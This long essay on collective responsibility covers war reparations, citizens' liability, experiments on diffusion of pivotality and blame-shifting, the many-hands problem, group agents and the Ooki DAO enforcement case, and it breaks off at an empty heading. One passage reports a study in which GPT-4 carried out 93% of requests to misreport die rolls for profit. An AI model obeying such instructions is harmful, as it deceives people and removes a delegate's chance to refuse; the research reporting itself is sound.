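Arendt's distinction lets a person say "we did this" without confessing to any wrongdoing of their own, but it does less to justify making citizens pay reparations. Arendt held that people cannot give up this kind of membership by any voluntary act, and being unable to leave a group seems, if anything, a reason not to charge someone for what it does. Later philosophers have therefore looked for a justification beyond membership.

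### What could make citizens liable to pay?

The British philosopher David Miller separates two kinds of responsibility, neither of which requires blame. Akhtar (2009), in *National Responsibility and Global Justice by David Miller*, describes *outcome responsibility* as responsibility for the results of one's own decisions and actions, and *remedial responsibility* as the responsibility to put a bad situation right. The person who caused the problem often has both, but remedial responsibility can also fall on someone who benefited from the problem, has the capacity to solve it, or belongs to the same community as the victims. Miller's account thus includes both the contribution principle and the capacity principle.

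Miller has two models of how a whole group can be responsible. In the *like-minded group* model, all the members of a mob are liable for the damage, including those who only ran alongside and shouted encouragement. In the *cooperative practice* model, people share the costs of an arrangement that benefits them all. Miller's example is an employee-run firm that pollutes. Employees who voted for a cleaner process and lost must still help pay for the clean-up, because they live off the firm's profits and had a fair chance to persuade the others.

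By this reasoning, the protester in Ohio is like the outvoted employees. She enjoys the protection of the American state and had a fair chance to oppose its policy. The same is true of the non-voter, who did not take that chance. The baker had no such chance, and Saddam's state, whatever benefits it gave him, also subjected him to a secret police force.

A nation may not be enough like a firm for this to work. *Miller's models and their applicability to nations* (Ulaş, 2011) argues that the comparison fails in several ways, and that like-mindedness becomes too vague to explain anything as groups get larger. One difference is that an employee who dislikes the firm can find another job much more easily than the protester can find another country.

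Steinhoff (2014), in *A Critique of David Miller's Like Minded Group and Cooperative Practice Models*, rejects both models. Miller says each rioter should bear an equal share partly because it may be impossible to work out who did what. Steinhoff compares this with a murder committed by one of two identical twins. The police cannot tell which twin did it, but that does not make both responsible.

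Steinhoff's example is decisive about punishment but less so about compensation. In 1948 the Supreme Court of California heard a case in which two hunters had carelessly fired in another man's direction. Only one had hit him in the eye, and nobody could show which. The court let him recover from both, because otherwise he would probably have got nothing. But both hunters had done something wrong, whereas one twin had not. The case therefore supports making all the rioters pay, but not making the protester pay.

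The political theorist Anna Stilz offers a reason that does apply to the protester. Drawing on Immanuel Kant, she argues that people cannot have secure rights without a state to define and enforce them. A state that protects its citizens' basic rights and gives them a say therefore has the authority to act in their name, even if they voted against its government. When it does wrong, they share the liability but not necessarily the blame. On this view, the three neighbours are liable but the baker is not, because a state that terrorises him has no authority to act in his name.

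One objection is that authorisation has limits. If you authorise an agent to sell your house and the agent burns down the house next door, you did not authorise the fire. Stilz could reply that the invasion is different, because defence is one of the main jobs people need a state to do, and Congress and the president followed the normal procedure. An agent who does the authorised job badly can still bind the person who appointed them. This reply is reasonable, though it would be weaker for a secret war that broke the state's own constitution.

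### Taking part

Avia Pasternak, another political theorist, bases liability on what citizens do. In *Who should pay for a state's wrongdoings?* (Pasternak, 2021), she argues that people act together when each intends to do their part towards a shared goal, as citizens do when they pay taxes, obey the law and vote. The outcome need not depend on any one citizen, and citizens need not agree with every policy. As long as they intend to support the state in general, they belong to the "we" that carries out its decisions, and must help to repair the damage.

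On Pasternak's view, the protester is therefore liable for the war she marched against. Schwenkenbecher's *Comments on Responsible Citizens, Irresponsible States* gives the example of Spain, where polls found that more than 90% of people rejected their government's decision to join the war. Spain could still charge nearly all of them for compensation. Schwenkenbecher expects many people to find this unjust, but also counts it as a strength of the view, because it explains why citizens cannot shed their responsibility simply by disagreeing.

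Pasternak adds that participation must be genuine. As Collins roughly explains the test in *Avia Pasternak, Responsible Citizens, Irresponsible States*, your participation is genuine if refusing would not be too burdensome, or if it would be but you would take part anyway. Most people in democracies report in surveys that they feel attached to their country, and Pasternak infers that most of them participate genuinely. Collins doubts that the surveys measure genuine participation, since people can feel strongly attached to a country that they would leave if they could.

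Most Iraqis also took part in Saddam's state, by serving in the army, attending rallies or informing on dissidents. But Pasternak thinks that, because of repression and brainwashing, they had little chance to consider whether they wanted to belong to it and strong reason to see it as forced on them. If that is right, the UNCC made the wrong people pay Iraq's reparations.

According to Pasternak, official deception can also cancel a citizen's liability when the state keeps "deep" secrets about activities that citizens would not accept as part of their common project. The false claims about Iraqi weapons probably do not amount to this kind of deception. Americans who believed them were wrong about the reason for the invasion, but they knew that their army was invading Iraq. Their mistaken belief does more to excuse them from blame than from having to pay.

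Some of Pasternak's exemptions are odd. Schwenkenbecher points out that gangsters who exploit the state without meaning to support it seem to owe nothing. People who feel alienated because they believe a baseless conspiracy theory about their government also seem to be exempt. If the non-voter stayed at home because he believed such a theory, he would apparently not owe the $180. Schwenkenbecher suggests requiring people to take reasonable care over their beliefs. It would be simpler to ask, as Stilz does, how the state has treated people instead of how they feel about it. This would still allow exemptions for groups that a democracy has seriously oppressed. Collins mentions African Americans and Indigenous Australians as people who may have good reason to feel alienated.

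Collins also questions Pasternak's basic argument, which compares joining a group to a gamble in which people give up control over what the others do and accept the results, good or bad. Collins replies that people usually act together to gain control over things they could not influence alone. If so, it is less clear why they should cover the losses when officials escape that control and start an unjust war.

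Stilz and Miller seem to have the better answer to Collins. The three neighbours get security and a legal order from a state that citizens have some control over, and such a state will sometimes do serious harm. It would be unfair for them to keep the benefits and leave Iraqis with the damage. This argument doesn't require any of them to have gambled. It only has to show that they have more reason to pay than the victims do, which is a fairly modest claim.

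The baker does not meet even this standard, because he was one of Saddam's victims too. Pasternak recommends finding ways to take compensation from the people who control repressive states. That would rarely raise enough, but the UNCC could have asked for much less. Individuals received under $12 billion of the $52.4 billion. The Kuwait Petroleum Corporation, which belonged to a rich state, could probably have borne more of its own losses with less suffering than the payments caused in Iraq.

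How a state raises the money also matters. Collins notes that cutting public services hurts the people who rely on them, and that borrowing can raise interest rates for other borrowers. A war tax on high incomes would treat the neighbours in Ohio more fairly than closing their local clinic.

### Who is to blame?

Eric Beerbohm, an American political theorist, thinks voters share some of the moral responsibility for injustice itself. According to a review of his book *In Our Name*, people who deliberately act together to bring about an injustice are its joint authors, while people who elect representatives who then act unjustly are more like accessories to a crime. He does not think it matters much whether a single vote decides the election, because every vote changes the final count and a bigger margin can help a president claim a mandate.

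But the timing of the vote matters a great deal. The review discusses a citizen who votes for an apparently just candidate who later supports an unjust war that nobody could have foreseen. Americans who voted for Bush in 2000 were roughly in this position. In November 2002, voters could look up how a member of Congress had voted on Iraq, and by the 2004 election inspectors had reported finding no stockpiles. Someone who voted for Bush in 2004 may have chosen him because of taxes or abortion, since an election offers only a few candidates, each with a whole set of policies. Still, an unjust war is important enough that the voter should have given it a lot of weight.

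In Beerbohm's view, voting for the other side does not clear the protester, because she still supports and benefits from the institutions that went to war. Not voting doesn't clear a citizen either, since failing to oppose injustice can also make someone an accessory. Beerbohm thinks citizens should try to offset their contribution to injustice, mainly by thinking carefully about justice and by protesting. According to the review, this could encourage a "narcissistic, and potentially neurotic" concern with keeping one's own hands clean. Someone who mainly wanted to stop the war might do better to spend an afternoon persuading an undecided neighbour than to march with people who already agreed.

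Beerbohm seems right about the voter but too hard on the protester. It is difficult to say what else the protester should have done, so she might owe her $180 without deserving any criticism. The non-voter deserves a little criticism, because voting against the war would have been easy, though a non-voter who was a carer with no free time has a good excuse.

The philosopher Holly Lawford-Smith goes to the other extreme and holds that ordinary citizens are hardly ever to blame for what their state does. On her account, the state consists of the government and the people it employs. Together they make up a *group agent*, an organisation that forms and acts on its own judgements and so can be to blame for its actions. Millions of separate voters are not a group agent, because they have no way to keep their collective decisions consistent over time. On this view, blame for the 2003 invasion falls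 on American officials, in proportion to their role and influence, and not on any of the three neighbours.

This has the strange consequence that a clerk who sorts letters for the US Postal Service shares the blame for the invasion, if only slightly, while someone who campaigned for it as a private citizen does not. Lawford-Smith replies that the clerk chose to work for the state, whereas citizens normally have no choice about belonging to it. But the campaigner also chose to campaign, and we can criticise him for that without deciding whether he is part of the state. *Are citizens responsible for global wrongs* (2023) similarly recommends looking at what individuals contributed to a wrong instead of blaming a citizenry as a whole.

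Lawford-Smith is surely right that officials deserve most of the blame. Bush could have stopped the American invasion with one decision, which no voter could have done. But blaming only the government does not settle who should pay, because its money comes from the public. If the US government had compensated Iraqis, all three neighbours would have helped to pay, however innocent they were.

### Being a legitimate target

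Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda, argued in 2002 that American civilians were legitimate targets because they chose their government and paid for its weapons. His conclusion does not follow, even though his premises resemble those Pasternak and Beerbohm use.

Under the laws of war, civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in the fighting, regardless of who is to blame. An Iraqi conscript in Kuwait in 1991 was a legitimate target, even though Saddam's officers might have shot him for deserting. Most of the politicians who cheered the invasion from their offices were not legitimate targets, though they may have been much more to blame. Soldiers were allowed to shoot at the conscript because he was helping to wage the war, whereas people are made to pay reparations because victims need compensation. Neither reason justifies killing a voter in Ohio,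 since that would neither stop an attack nor compensate anyone.

Some philosophers think that moral responsibility for an unjust war can make people liable to attack. Jeff McMahan, the best known of them, still holds that ordinary civilians almost always bear too little responsibility to be liable. Death cannot be proportionate to a very small share of responsibility, though a debt of $180 can be.

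### Does sharing control spread responsibility or weaken it?

Applied to the four people, the theories give roughly these results:

| | Subject | Baker in Basra | Voter | Protester | Non-voter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arendt | Political responsibility, without guilt | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Miller | Paying | Probably not | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stilz | Paying | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pasternak | Paying | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, if his participation is genuine |
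| Beerbohm | Moral responsibility | Outside the theory, which is about democracies | Yes, as an accessory | Yes, but her protest offsets it | Yes, through inaction |
| Lawford-Smith | Blame | No | No | No | No |

Democracy seems to make more people liable to pay reparations. Each person's small influence does little to prevent this, because the bill can be divided so that a small share of control goes with a small share of the payment. How somebody voted also makes little difference to what they owe. One vote among a hundred million is a weak basis for blame, however, so blame depends much more on what people knew and what they did apart from voting. A newspaper editor who campaigned for the war would have more to answer for than an ordinary voter.

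A rule that charges the citizens of democracies and excuses the subjects of dictators is uncomfortable. It could look like a penalty for having free elections, and it gives less protection to people who live next to dictatorships. But the alternative is to make people like the baker pay for decisions they could have opposed only by risking their lives. The rule would also give democratic voters a reason to be careful about wars, and Saddam's subjects could not have acted on such a reason.

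### Who could have sent America a bill?

All this makes little practical difference to the three neighbours, since nobody was in a position to charge them. The Security Council created the UNCC, and the United States and Britain each have a veto there, so they would have had to agree to a commission on their own invasion. The UNCC's governing body consisted of whichever states were on the Security Council at the time. Iraq could address it and comment on some claims, but could not appeal against its awards.

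A court might not have helped either. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States owed Nicaragua reparations for arming rebels there and mining its waters. The United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply, and never paid.

The UNCC's closure is another example. On 22 February 2022 the Security Council voted unanimously that the commission had completed its work. Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, presided over the meeting (United Nations, 2022). Two days later Russia, which also has a veto, launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

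Iraq could fairly complain that the Security Council held it to a rule that the Council's strongest members would never apply to themselves. This does not cancel what Iraq owed. If the police catch only poor thieves, those thieves should still return what they stole. Iraq also formally accepted its liability, although a defeated country under sanctions had little choice. But selective enforcement does undermine the claim that the scheme held power to account. It charged a weak state's population about $3,000 each and much stronger states nothing, which is the opposite of making accountability rise with power.

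States can sometimes get round a veto. In November 2022 the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, called for a register of the damage in Ukraine, and the Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation, set it up the following year. But the register only records what Russia owes, whereas the UNCC could collect what Iraq owed because the Security Council controlled Iraq's oil exports.

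The remaining place to hold the invading governments to account was at home, where British and American voters could remove them. In Britain, a public inquiry concluded in 2016 that the government had joined the invasion before exhausting the peaceful options. But the Iraqis whom the invasion harmed could not vote in either country. This is no defect under Grant and Keohane's delegation model, since voters gave the governments their power, but it is a very serious one under their participation model, which holds that the people affected by power should judge how it is used.

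The capacity principle also gives the citizens of powerful states a duty that doesn't depend on guilt. Other countries can restrain a weak state with sanctions or a court order, but a state with a veto can often be restrained only by its own citizens. The principle implies that they should try to restrain it, each in proportion to what they can do, and that they have more reason to try than the citizens of a state that others can stop. For most people, this requires only voting carefully and sometimes protesting, as the protester did.

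## Group votes and the death of a mouse: does sharing a decision weaken responsibility?

The three neighbours in Ohio could each say that the invasion of Iraq would have gone ahead whatever they did. Members of much smaller groups, such as committees and company boards, often say the same about their own votes. If this excuse is valid, spreading control among many people could leave nobody responsible for a serious harm.

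Sharing a decision might weaken any of three kinds of responsibility. *Felt* responsibility is how far people think they are answerable for an outcome, *attributed* responsibility is how far others think they are, and *actual* responsibility is how far they really are. Researchers can measure what people feel and whom they blame, but counting opinions can't settle the moral question of whether the blame is deserved.

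### Eight people and eight mice

Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, offered 252 people in Bonn, mostly students, a choice between €10 and the life of a healthy young mouse. Everyone first saw a video of gas killing four mice. Then 124 people decided alone, each about one mouse. The other 128 were in groups of eight, and each group had eight mice. The members all chose at the same time, and anyone who chose the money got €10 whatever the others did. But if even one member took the money, all eight mice died. (The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise all have died, so the experiment saved some of them, but participants learned this only afterwards.)

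Among the people who decided alone, 46.0% took the money, compared with 58.6% of those in groups. The effect on the mice was much larger, because at least one member of each of the sixteen groups took the money, so all of the groups' mice died.

A group member was pivotal only if the other seven all refused the money. If each refused as often as the average member, the chance of that was about 0.2%. Participants thought it was far higher, with about half putting it above 10% and a quarter above 35%. The less likely people thought they were to be pivotal, the more likely they were to take the money.

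Falk and colleagues explain this as a calculation. Suppose saving eight mice is worth €50 to somebody. Alone, that person would turn down €10 to save them. In a group, if they think there is a 10% chance that refusing will make the difference, refusing is worth only €5 to them on average, so they take the money. Each person who reasons this way also makes the others' refusals less likely to matter. But not everyone calculated this way, since about 18% of those who were certain their choice would make no difference still refused the money.

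The difference between 46.0% and 58.6% is only just statistically significant, but a second experiment found a larger one. People chose between keeping €10 and giving €15 to a charity for children with cancer, and in groups of eight a single selfish choice destroyed the whole group's donation. Of the people deciding alone, 39.7% kept the money, compared with 58.3% of those in groups. When the researchers asked everyone to choose again without warning, the share keeping the money rose by another 12.5 percentage points in the groups and hardly at all among people deciding alone. In another version, group members chose one after another and could see what had happened so far. Of the 153 people who found that somebody had already destroyed the donation, only eight turned down the money.

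So the study is fairly good evidence that this kind of group made people behave worse. It is weaker evidence about felt responsibility, because it measured people's choices and their beliefs about being pivotal, not how responsible they felt. Someone could take the €10 while feeling wholly responsible, or because the mice seemed doomed anyway.

The result also depends on how the experiment divided power. Any one member could kill all eight mice by taking the money, so saving them required all eight members to refuse it. If the mice had died only when all eight took the money, any one member could have saved them by refusing, and most of the mice would probably have survived.

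### The chance of deciding a vote

Most committees use majority rule, under which one member can neither cause nor prevent a harm alone. Suppose a committee has 2n+1 members, and each votes yes or no by tossing a fair coin. A member is pivotal when the other 2n members split evenly. Those members can vote in 2^(2n) equally likely ways, and the number of ways that produce a tie is C(2n,n), the number of ways to pick n people out of 2n. The chance of being pivotal is therefore:

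C(2n,n) / 2^(2n)

When one member of a committee of three votes, the other two can vote in four equally likely ways, two of which are ties, so the chance that the member's vote decides the outcome is 0.50. The chance is 0.27 with nine members and 0.08 with 101.

Whether an 8% chance excuses a member depends on what is at stake. If the 101 members are deciding whether to demolish 1,000 homes, an 8% chance of saving all of them is worth as much, on average, as saving 80 for certain. An official who could save 80 homes just by raising a hand would clearly have a duty to do it. Making the committee four times as large only cuts the chance by about half, so if the number of people affected grows as fast as the number of voters, each vote becomes more important on average.

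This argument assumes that the coins are fair. If each of the other 100 members has a 60% chance of voting for demolition, the chance of being pivotal drops from 8% to about 1%. In a national election with a clear favourite, the chance is practically zero. A voter who knows the result is settled needs some other reason to think their vote matters.

### The hundred bandits

The British philosopher Jonathan Glover attacked a similar excuse in a 1975 paper, which appeared in Polish as Glover (2003), *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*. In his example, a hundred armed bandits come to a village where a hundred people are having lunch, and each bandit steals one villager's plate of beans. A week later the bandits are hungry again but now have scruples. Each plate holds a hundred beans, and nobody can notice the loss of one, so this time each bandit takes one bean from every plate.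 The villagers are exactly as hungry as they were the week before, but the bandits leave "pleased to have done no harm", in the English text quoted in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013).

Glover concludes that a harm too small to notice should count as a fraction of the noticeable harm it adds to, not as zero. He calls this the *principle of divisibility*. By this principle, each bandit is as much to blame as in the first raid, because he still took a hundred beans, which is one lunch.

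The principle covers pollution, or using a heater during a power shortage, where each act makes things slightly worse. But Glover did not apply it to votes. A candidate who wins by 400 votes is no more elected than one who wins by 399, so the extra vote adds nothing to the result. Likewise, once one member of the group has taken the money, the mice die whether or not a second member takes it. Glover thought that people who know their vote will not change the result need other reasons to cast it, such as keeping up their party's morale, since a party that does badly now may attract even fewer voters next time.

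That is a plausible account of duty. If the mice will certainly die, there is less reason to refuse the money, and someone might do more good by taking the €10 and giving it to an animal shelter. But it would be a bad account of blame. Suppose five members of a housing board vote unanimously, and unjustly, to evict a family. Each can truthfully say that the family would have lost its home by four votes to one anyway. If that cleared one of them, it would clear all five, and nobody would be to blame for something they all chose to do. A bare majority could even escape blame by recruiting one more supporter. So actual responsibility cannot require being pivotal, and it seems enough that each member knowingly helped to bring about the eviction.

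### Whom do people punish?

Bartling, Fischbacher and Schudy (2014), in *Pivotality and Responsibility Attribution in Sequential Voting*, measured how responsible people held voters by letting them pay to punish those voters. They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of six, and three members of each group voted on how to divide 30 points, each worth three Swiss francs. The equal division gave everyone five points. The unequal one gave each voter nine and each non-voter one. The voters chose one after another, in view of the others. Afterwards, one randomly chosen non-voter could give up a point to take up to seven points from the voters.

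When the unequal division won, voters lost these amounts on average:

| What the voter did | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Voted for the equal division | 0.15 |
| Voted for the unequal division after the result was settled | 0.86 |
| Voted for the unequal division while the result was open, without completing the majority | 1.72 |
| Cast the vote that completed the majority | 2.12 |

The 0.86 points matter because they show that people attribute some responsibility to voters who could not have changed anything. The extra punishment for completing the majority is harder to justify. When the first and third voters chose the unequal division and the second did not, both votes for it were necessary, but the third voter lost 2.39 points and the first only 1.68. People may have been reacting to who voted last.

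The finding of extra punishment may not be reliable either. A later dissertation, *An Experimental Study on Responsibility Attribution in Sequential Decision-Making*, did not reproduce it, and found that punishment depended on how unkind a vote was. In the Zurich data, too, a vote's unkindness predicted punishment better than its position did. It is safer to conclude that people mostly judge group members by what they voted for.

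Some voters still tried to avoid casting the decisive vote. Bartling and colleagues identified 43 voters who always chose the unequal division when they voted last and the result depended on them. Nine of them voted for the equal division when they voted second and the first voter had chosen the unequal one. They were probably hoping that the last voter would complete the majority and take the blame. On average, this tactic earned a second voter 7.75 points instead of 7.10.

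Outsiders need to know how each committee member voted to hold that member to account, but publishing the votes also gives members a reason to let a colleague cast the unpopular vote. The Bank of England, for example, publishes the votes of the committee that sets interest rates, so that its members are "individually accountable for their decisions".

### Handing the decision to somebody else

A person with power can also avoid an unpopular decision by giving it to someone else. Machiavelli advised princes to do this, and *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) tested whether it works. In groups of four, the first player could divide 20 points equally, choose an unequal division that favoured the first and second players, or let the second player choose between the two divisions. One of the other two players could then punish anyone in the group.

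First players who chose the unequal division themselves lost 4.27 points on average. If they delegated and the second player chose it, they lost only 1.31 points and the second player lost 3.96. The two players' total punishment was about five points either way, but delegation moved most of it to the second player. First players seem to have expected this, because only 17% delegated when nobody could punish them, compared with 56% when somebody could. In a ten-round version, the losers never learned to punish delegation more severely, and first players delegated more often over time.

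Another version of the game casts doubt on the idea that first players deserved to lose less because delegating gave the second player a chance to be fair. In this version, first players could delegate to a computerised die with a 40% chance of choosing the unequal division. The same share of second players had chosen it, and other people who were asked to guess that share answered 34% on average. So delegating to the die and delegating to a person carried about the same risk for the losers. But first players whose die came up unequal lost 2.98 points, more than twice as much as those who had delegated to a person. The best explanation is that a person, unlike a die, can take the blame. If so, attributed responsibility is a poor guide to the actual responsibility of someone who delegates.

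Delegating a decision to a machine raises a further problem, because the machine may be less likely than a person to refuse. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, paid people one to six cents per die roll, depending on the number they reported, so lying was profitable. When people reported the rolls themselves, 95% were honest. About 75% were honest when they had to write rules telling a machine what to report. Honesty fell to about half when they chose examples to train the machine, and to about 15% when they set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". The last figure may exaggerate the dishonesty a little, since it counts anyone who chose less than full accuracy as a cheat. But the pattern suggests that people cheat more when they can get a machine to lie for them without explicitly telling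 it to.

In a later experiment, people wrote instructions in ordinary language and asked machines to cheat about as often as they asked other people to. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* reports that human agents carried out 42% of the requests to cheat as much as possible, although they lost money by refusing, while GPT-4, a language model from 2023, carried out 93%. GPT-4 complied much less often when a warning explicitly banned misreporting. It is now several generations old, so the figure may not apply to current models. Still, replacing a human delegate with an obedient machine removes a second chance for somebody to refuse.

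These experiments with machines measured what people asked for and what they got. Köbis and colleagues also asked participants about their moral emotions but found no clear pattern, so it is unclear whether people who cheated through a machine felt less responsible.

### Many hands

In a large organisation, unlike in experiments, people often cannot see who did what. Bovens discusses this as the problem of many hands. Dennis Thompson, the American political theorist who named the problem in 1980, argued that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result.

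A good example from business is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in March 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The sailor who should have closed the doors was asleep. The officer who should have made sure they were closed thought he had seen the sailor on his way to do it. The captain could not see the doors from the bridge and assumed they were shut because nobody had told him otherwise. Managers on shore had turned down captains' requests for a warning light.

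Thompson objects to simply blaming the person at the top, because leaders often have little to do with a particular failure, and taking full responsibility can become a ritual that has no consequences for them. President John F. Kennedy's approval rating rose after he accepted responsibility for the failed invasion of Cuba in 1961. Blaming everybody in the organisation would be no better, since the ferry's cooks would then be as guilty as the managers who refused the warning light.

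Like Bovens, Thompson prefers to judge each person separately. He asks whether what they did, or failed to do, contributed to the outcome. If it did, he asks whether they acted out of ignorance or under compulsion, and whether the ignorance was their own fault. He does not accept the excuse that somebody else would have done the same. Nor does Andrew Fastow, who went to prison for helping to hide the losses of the American energy company Enron. In an interview that Falk and colleagues quote, Fastow said that if he had refused, the company would have found another finance chief, "but that doesn't excuse it".

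This seems the right way to assign blame to individuals, but their combined blame may not match the seriousness of what happened. Falling asleep on duty and making a hasty assumption are ordinary faults, but 193 people died as a result. Some philosophers think the rest of the responsibility belongs to the organisation itself.

### A panel that contradicts itself

Christian List and Philip Pettit, who developed this view together, start from a puzzle about voting. Suppose three judges have to decide whether a builder must pay for a wall that fell down. The law says that the builder must pay if there was a duty to test the ground and the builder failed to do it properly. The judges see the case like this:

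| | Was there a duty? | Did the builder fail in it? | Must the builder pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

(Judge C means the testing was inadequate, whether or not the builder had a duty to do it.) Each judge is consistent. But majorities find that there was a duty, that the builder failed to meet it, and that the builder owes nothing. Together, these findings contradict the law that all three judges accept.

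The panel can resolve this by voting only on the last question, in which case the builder pays nothing. Or it can vote on the first two questions and accept what follows, in which case the builder has to pay although two of the three judges disagree. The judges' opinions are the same either way, so whoever chooses the procedure decides the case. A chair who makes that choice has more power than the other members, and more responsibility, even with only one vote.

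List and Pettit proved in 2002 that the puzzle does not depend on majority voting. They considered procedures that accept any consistent opinions from the members, treat the members equally, and settle every question by the same rule, using only the members' opinions on that question. When the questions are connected as the judges' are, no such procedure can guarantee that the group reaches a complete and consistent set of judgements.

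A court or company cannot do its job if it contradicts itself from one month to the next. To stay consistent, it must sometimes accept a judgement that most of its members reject. List and Pettit infer that such a group has judgements of its own, which we cannot discover just by polling its members. They call it a group agent, the term Lawford-Smith applies to the state.

Pettit argues that a group agent is fit to be held responsible if it meets the same conditions as a person. It must face a choice that matters morally, be able to understand and judge the options, and have control over which one it takes. A company with a board, a way of collecting information and staff who carry out its decisions can meet all three. Pettit also argues, on practical grounds, that if only individuals could be responsible, people could organise themselves so that each committed only a small fault, or none,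 while together they did enormous harm.

The puzzle alone does not show that groups can deserve blame. A formula for allocating school places can also give results that none of its designers wanted, and nobody blames the formula. But a company can listen to a complaint, work out what went wrong and change its procedures. That is a good reason to make it explain itself and pay for the harm, even if we doubt that it can be guilty in the way a person can.

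English law was slow to accept this. The official inquiry into the ferry disaster found that "the disease of sloppiness" had infected the company from top to bottom. Prosecutors charged the company with manslaughter, but the case collapsed in 1990 because the law required them to show that at least one senior person was individually guilty. Parliament changed the rule in 2007, and a jury can now convict a company for the way its senior managers organised its work.

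### Can members hide behind the group?

Critics worry that blaming the group lets its members avoid blame. For example, a company pays a fine and its shareholders lose a little money, but the managers who made the decision keep their jobs. Judge B could similarly say that the panel, not Judge B, made the builder pay.

Pettit answers that the group's responsibility adds to its members' responsibility rather than replacing it. Judge B's opinion that there was a duty helped produce the verdict, and Judge B still has to defend it. Managers still have to explain why they refused the warning light. In principle, this reply is complete. The family in the housing case could blame the board for having no proper system for appeals and each member for voting to evict them.

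In practice, investigators have limited time, and a company may pay a large sum to end an inquiry before anyone has asked who did what. The US Department of Justice was worried about this in 2015, when it told prosecutors to give companies credit for cooperating only if they handed over what they knew about the individuals involved. Under a rule like this, holding the group responsible helps investigators reach its members. Without one, the objection is strong, because the people who benefit most from blaming the company often control what it tells investigators.

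### Voters and divided governments

Elections allow a much larger test of how people assign responsibility. G. Bingham Powell and Guy Whitten suspected that voters would punish a government for a bad economy only if they could tell that it had been in charge. Their 1993 study compared 102 elections in 19 democracies. They judged responsibility to be less clear where, for example, several parties shared power in a coalition, the government lacked a majority, or its opponents controlled a second chamber of parliament. Governments with poor economic records tended to lose votes where responsibility was clear, but the economy made much less difference where it was not.

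Later studies have given mixed results. In 2000 Terry Royed, Kevin Leyden and Stephen Borrelli re-examined Powell and Whitten's claim and found little support for it. But Raymond Duch and Randolph Stevenson found in 2008, as Bartling and colleagues note, that voters were more likely to credit or blame single-party majority governments than coalitions for the economy. In 2013 Sara Hobolt, James Tilley and Susan Banducci separated two factors that the original study had combined, how united the government was and how far the constitution divided power, and found that voters' judgements depended more on the first. This suggests that a country can have checks and balances such as a strong second chamber or independent courts without losing much accountability at elections.

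Votes are an imperfect measure of whom people blame. Someone may think a coalition has managed the economy terribly and still vote for one of its parties because they like that party's policy on schools, or because the opposition looks worse. Voters may also be right to blame a coalition party less if it argued against a bad policy and lost. But if they are lenient only because they can't work out who was responsible, a minister who ruins the pension system has a better chance of keeping the job in a quarrelling coalition than in a united government, even though the harm to pensioners is the same.

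## Ooki DAO: who answers for an organisation with no managers?

A *decentralised autonomous organisation*, or DAO, may have no directors, no registered company and no office, and its members may not know each other's names. People usually set one up to run *smart contracts* on a *blockchain*, a public record of transactions copied across many independent computers. Smart contracts are programs that carry out a transaction automatically once a user meets their conditions, for example by releasing a digital asset when payment arrives. The DAO issues tokens, which people can buy and sell. Token holders vote on changes to the software and on how to spend the DAO's money, normally with one vote per token.

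### How a trading company became a DAO

From June 2019, Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner's company, bZeroX, ran a blockchain platform where anyone could bet on the prices of digital currencies with borrowed money. A trader who expected one currency to rise against another could put down a deposit and take a position that would gain five times the rise. US law requires ordinary customers to place such bets on a registered exchange, which has to guard against manipulation. Firms that take the orders must also register and check who their customers are. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which enforces these rules, said in its *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief and Civil Monetary Penalties* (2022) that bZeroX had never registered and had advertised its lack of identity checks as an advantage.

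bZeroX held "administrator keys", which let it rewrite the smart contracts, move the funds in them and stop trading. When somebody manipulated the platform in February 2020 and customers lost money, the company used the keys to stop trading and repair the code. It could not tell who had manipulated the platform because it had not checked anyone's identity.

In August 2021 bZeroX handed control of its platform to a DAO, which later took the name Ooki. The platform kept running as before and collected the same kinds of fees. The CFTC alleged that the founders wanted to put the platform beyond the reach of the law. One of them had told users that when regulators asked the platform to comply, there would be "nothing we can really do because we've given it all to the community".

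But the community could do a lot, because it now had the keys. Token holders discussed proposals on a forum, usually held a trial vote and then a binding one, and authorised individuals to carry out the result. In September 2021 they approved a budget for marketing, development and legal expenses. That December, after a thief tricked one of the DAO's developers and stole funds, they voted to compensate some of the users who lost money. Presumably they could also have voted to check customers' identities. Even without a board, the DAO has a fair claim to be a group agent in List and Pettit's sense, because it can make and carry out decisions like these.

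### Is everyone who votes a member?

On 22 September 2022 the CFTC (2022) announced that bZeroX and its founders, Bean and Kistner, had agreed to settle and pay a $250,000 penalty. It also sued Ooki DAO, arguing that the DAO was an *unincorporated association*, like a club that has never registered as a company, and that its members were the token holders who had voted. It held Bean and Kistner liable both for controlling bZeroX and for being members of the DAO. It based their liability as members on a state-law doctrine that each member of a profit-making association can be liable for all of its debts.

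One of the CFTC's commissioners objected. Mersinger (2022), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Summer K. Mersinger Regarding Enforcement Actions*, agreed that a DAO has to obey the law and that the founders should be held liable. But suppose holders A and B own the same tokens, and the DAO holds a single vote on something unrelated to trading rules. A votes and B doesn't. Under the CFTC's definition, A is now personally liable, perhaps without knowing it, for anything illegal the DAO does, and B is not. The definition would even cover someone who voted to make the DAO comply with the law, so the safe course for every holder would be never to vote.

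Mersinger added that the CFTC had taken its doctrine from two contract disputes and a case about a broken leg, and had never warned anyone that the doctrine would apply to them. She would have charged the founders with aiding and abetting, which requires knowing about the wrongdoing and intentionally helping with it.

She seems right about ordinary voters. Voting shows that someone took part, but not that they knew about the offence or could have stopped it. Pasternak's theory might support the CFTC, since under it even the protester in Ohio must pay for a war she voted against. But the protester's share was $180, while a token holder could in principle owe the whole debt. Taking part may justify charging someone a share, but it is a poor reason to make them pay for everybody.

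### Nobody came to court

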